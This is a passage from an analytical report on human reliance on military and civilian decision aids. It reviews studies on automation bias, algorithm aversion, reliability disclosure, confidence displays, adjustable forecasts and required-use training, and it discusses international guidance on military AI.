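| 50% | 25 | 5 | 15 | 10 more |

The operator rejects correct advice less often in every row, so an experimenter who counted only those rejections would conclude that the briefing worked with all three aids. Even with the best aid, the benefit disappears if following a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

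Designers can make an aid more accurate instead of trying to persuade operators to use it, but operators may not take full advantage of the improvement. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had 127 people decide whether a signal was present, with and without an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants, then compared performance with that of an optimal strategy. Participants fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which they had most to gain.

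A better aid can improve people's performance even as the gap between their actual score and the best possible score grows. If the best possible score rises from 80% to 95% and the actual score from 78% to 85%, the gap grows from two points to ten. An armed force that buys a more accurate aid may therefore get much less benefit than the aid could provide unless it also changes how people use it.

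### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Disclosing an aid's reliability should help operators decide how much weight to give it. Useful disclosure is harder when one of the aid's outputs can mean several things, as with some devices that help soldiers tell friend from foe. These devices send a query that a friendly transponder answers. If no answer comes back, the device reports "unknown", and the target could be hostile, neutral, or a friend whose transponder is broken or missing.

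The meaning of "unknown" depends on both the equipment and who is nearby. The table assumes that 90% of friendly soldiers have a working transponder.

| Among 100 people | 50 friendly, 30 hostile, 20 neutral | 80 friendly, 10 hostile, 10 neutral |
|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" replies | 45 | 72 |
| "Unknown" replies | 55 | 28 |
| Share of "unknown" replies that are hostile | 55% | 36% |
| Share of "unknown" replies that are friendly | 9% | 29% |

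A soldier who learns only that the transponders work 90% of the time cannot tell whether "unknown" means a 9% or a 29% chance of shooting a friend. He also needs an estimate of how many friends are in the area.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of disclosing an aid's reliability in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (2009). Twenty-four participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by changes in response bias, which is a person's readiness to give one answer over another, regardless of how well they can tell the targets apart.

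Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more appropriately than those who did not. This is better evidence than a general rise in acceptance, because adjusting appropriately means relying less on a poorer aid as well as more on a better one. But a change in bias reduces one kind of error while increasing another, and it does not show that participants became better at recognising when a particular reply was misleading.

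In this experiment, trust correlated with both reliance and belief in the aid's reliability, but belief did not correlate with reliance. With 24 participants, only a fairly strong correlation would have been easy to detect.

Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher, described another result in an email quoted in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. When his team told people which way an automatic target detector was biased, their identifications followed that bias more closely. People also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. The detector was therefore worth using, but it is less clear that telling people about its bias helped. Someone who knows that a detector gives too many alarms should discount them, and following the bias more closely could mean that people did the opposite.

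Disclosing an aid's average error can also fail to persuade people to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 participants in a university laboratory that a statistical model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use the model exactly as it was or not at all, only 32% chose it. When they chose, they had no matching figure for their own forecasts, which they needed for a comparison. In a later experiment with the same task, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles. An armed force could give operators both numbers by scoring them with and without the aid in training.

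### Showing how confident the aid is

An average also doesn't show that some verdicts are more reliable than others. Suppose an aid gives high-confidence verdicts on 150 slides, 147 of them correct, and low-confidence verdicts on another 50, 33 of them correct. Its overall reliability is 90%. If the operator is right on 75% of both sets, following every verdict produces 20 errors. Following only the high-confidence verdicts and using his own judgement on the rest produces about 15 or 16.

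Showing the aid's confidence in each verdict would therefore help him choose the verdicts to reject, which a briefing on the aid's average performance cannot do. However, the slides on which the aid has low confidence may be hard for him too. If he is right on only 60% of them, he makes 20 errors on his own, compared with 17 if he follows the aid. He should then accept even its low-confidence verdicts, and a display that led him to reject them would make his results worse.

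A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that people became more accurate when an AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The researcher attributed this to people treating the AI's assessment and their own as separate pieces of evidence, although the two partly repeated the same information.

Operators can easily count the same evidence twice when they and an aid judge the same picture. If the odds that it shows a soldier start even, and the operator and the aid each put the chance at 80%, the combined figure should be about 94% if their assessments are independent. If both are responding to the same dark patch, it should stay at 80%. Operators would need to know what information the aid uses, as well as how sure it is.

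There is little comparable evidence from military participants. In the simulated house search, civilians' trust fell less after the drone's error when a percentage was stated, but they had no option to accept or reject the drone's advice.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that reassure

The explanation in the Fort Sill research seems to have reassured students at least as much as it informed them, since it raised reliance even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it. Researchers could test whether an explanation informs people by looking at individual slides. Students who learn that shadows confuse a detector should become more sceptical of its alarms on slides with shadows and less sceptical elsewhere. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information narrowed the gap between machine and human intelligence, but that does not show whether officers became better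 at spotting bad targets.

Explanations also take time to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues report a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory test of 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did the same four kinds of task as those in the laboratory's study of self-started automation. Software estimated each aviator's workload, predicted it five seconds ahead, and selected a task to automate when the load became too high.

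Each aviator completed four sessions, two with a display that showed what the automation was doing and why, and two with a display that showed much less. With the fuller display, aviators had a higher workload, understood the situation less well and were worse at anticipating what would happen next. A combined measure of trust did not differ statistically significantly between the displays (p = 0.098).

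Vogl and colleagues recommend sparse displays for busy periods of flight and fuller ones for training or on request. This fits their results, because the aviators had to read the extra information while doing four other jobs. The recommendation does not rule out explaining a detector's weaknesses before a watch begins, when nothing competes for the operator's attention. The trust measures did not separate sensible reliance from misuse, so the study cannot show whether the fuller display would have helped aviators catch an aid's errors.

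### Letting operators adjust the advice

The clearest evidence that a remedy can change people's choices comes from civilian forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or rely entirely on their own, and they earned more money for accurate forecasts. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

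| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People found permission to change a forecast by two percentiles almost as attractive as permission to change it by ten, although the model's typical error was far larger than either. On average, those who could move a forecast by two percentiles moved it by only 1.33, and those who could move it by ten moved it by only 5. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than they wanted to correct the model. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could alter them, so the wish was not specific to algorithms.

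At this point participants knew that the model was imperfect but had not seen its errors. In a third experiment, with 818 people online, the researchers assigned each person a way of using the model for ten forecasts, told them how far off those forecasts were, and let them choose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to keep using the model in some form.

People who could adjust the model in the first round were later more willing to use it unchanged (30%, compared with 12% of those who had to use its exact forecasts). Part of this difference may have arisen because the second group made no forecasts of their own and so never learned how badly they would have done.

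In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2, and those who chose unlimited adjustment missed by 20.3. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so the people who made limited adjustments showed little ability to find and correct the model's bad forecasts. They did well because the limit kept them close to a model that forecast better than they did.

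Limited control thus increases acceptance of good and bad forecasts alike, as the enthusiastic briefing did. It helped here because the model forecast better than its users. If the model had been worse than they were, the same limit would have kept them from fully correcting its larger mistakes. When a forecast is wrong by 40 percentiles, someone who can move it by only ten still misses by at least 30.

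That makes the remedy hard to apply to military work. A planner can shift a recommended route slightly, and a pilot might set the margin at which a warning sounds, but an operator cannot make a small adjustment to a verdict of "hostile". The closest equivalent is the version that let people overrule half of the forecasts. Such a quota would be indefensible for strikes, because an officer who had used up his overrides would have to approve a target he believed was wrong.

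Operators can also control when the automation starts. Vogl and colleagues compared sessions in which the automation waited for the aviator's consent with sessions in which it took over a task by itself. Requiring consent improved the combined measure of trust and helped aviators keep track of what was happening. But neither the amount of automation they used nor their answers to the trust questionnaire differed significantly. The main sign of greater trust was that they looked less at tasks the automation was handling.

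Monitoring automation less is an advantage if it needs little watching, but if it is about to fail, watching it less is the same complacency that causes errors of omission. Although the researchers interpret the reduced monitoring as better calibration, this interpretation would be more convincing if aviators had watched a poor system more closely than a good one.

### Making people use the aid first

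An operator who gives up on an aid early may never see enough of its work to change his mind. One possible remedy is to require him to use it for a while. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, where participants gathered evidence about ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. During training, they had to collect a large amount of evidence and use the aid often. Afterwards, they chose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

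After training that required them to use the aid, participants could choose whether to use it. They then collected less evidence and used the aid less than in training, but performed better than in trials without it. The aid could have produced this improvement even if its use had never been required, and practice at the task could also have helped. Comparing these participants with others who had been free to choose from the start would isolate the effect of the training.

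Calculations suggest that requiring operators to use an aid at first could help considerably. The poorly informed operator in the earlier example stops using an aid for good once his estimate of its accuracy falls below his own, which is 75%. He has a 26% chance of abandoning an aid that is right 90% of the time. If a trainer requires him to use it for the first 20 slides and tells him the right answers, that chance falls to about 2%.

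The same training would do little harm with a poor aid. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, following it for 20 slides adds three errors on average, all in the classroom. By the end, only about one trainee in eight would still think the aid was at least as good as they were. In principle, required use with feedback can therefore reduce disuse without encouraging misuse, because trainees see how well the aid performs instead of being urged to trust it.

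The effect of training depends on the feedback and on how closely the training resembles the job. An aid that does well against practice targets may do much worse in an unfamiliar place. A short course may also contain too few errors. If an aid is right 90% of the time, about 12% of trainees would see no mistake in 20 slides and would meet their first one on duty. Trainers could deliberately include some typical failures, provided they also tell trainees how rare those failures are. Otherwise, trainees will leave with too low an opinion of the aid.

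Operators may also need to see their scores. In Ranes and colleagues' study of self-started automation, aviators performed better when they used the automation more, but did not report feeling less busy. Someone who judged the automation by how hard the work felt could easily have concluded that it was not helping.

### What military guidance asks for

International guidance on military AI pays more attention to automation bias than to disuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes two passages, neither of which mentions algorithm aversion or disuse. A declaration endorsed by nearly 60 states calls for training in the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems and in reducing automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

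The declaration can still be read as covering both too little trust and too much. Understanding a system's capabilities gives operators a reason to accept its good advice, and understanding its limitations gives them a reason to check the rest. The expert group's passage is narrower, because a force could satisfy it by making its personnel suspicious of every recommendation, including the correct ones.

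*What is Human in Judgment?* gives two reasons for the imbalance. AI errors currently tend to look plausible, so accepting them is the more obvious danger. People also tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act, even when the results are equally bad.

This second reason applies to a proposed strike, where rejecting the advice usually means holding fire, but it does not apply to every kind of advice. A soldier who rejects a correct "friendly" reply may shoot someone on his own side, and a pilot who switches off a collision-avoidance system may fly into the ground. Training that addressed only automation bias could make such disuse more common.

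The way instructors test training can also hide disuse. If every recommendation in an exercise is wrong, a trainee can get full marks by rejecting them all. Skitka's analysis of training against commission errors had a similar weakness, because it covered only the events on which the monitor had failed. Instructors could identify trainees who had merely become more suspicious by mixing right and wrong advice and scoring the responses to each separately. At a realistic error rate, the exercise would have to be fairly long, because an aid that is right 90% of the time gives only about ten wrong recommendations in 100.
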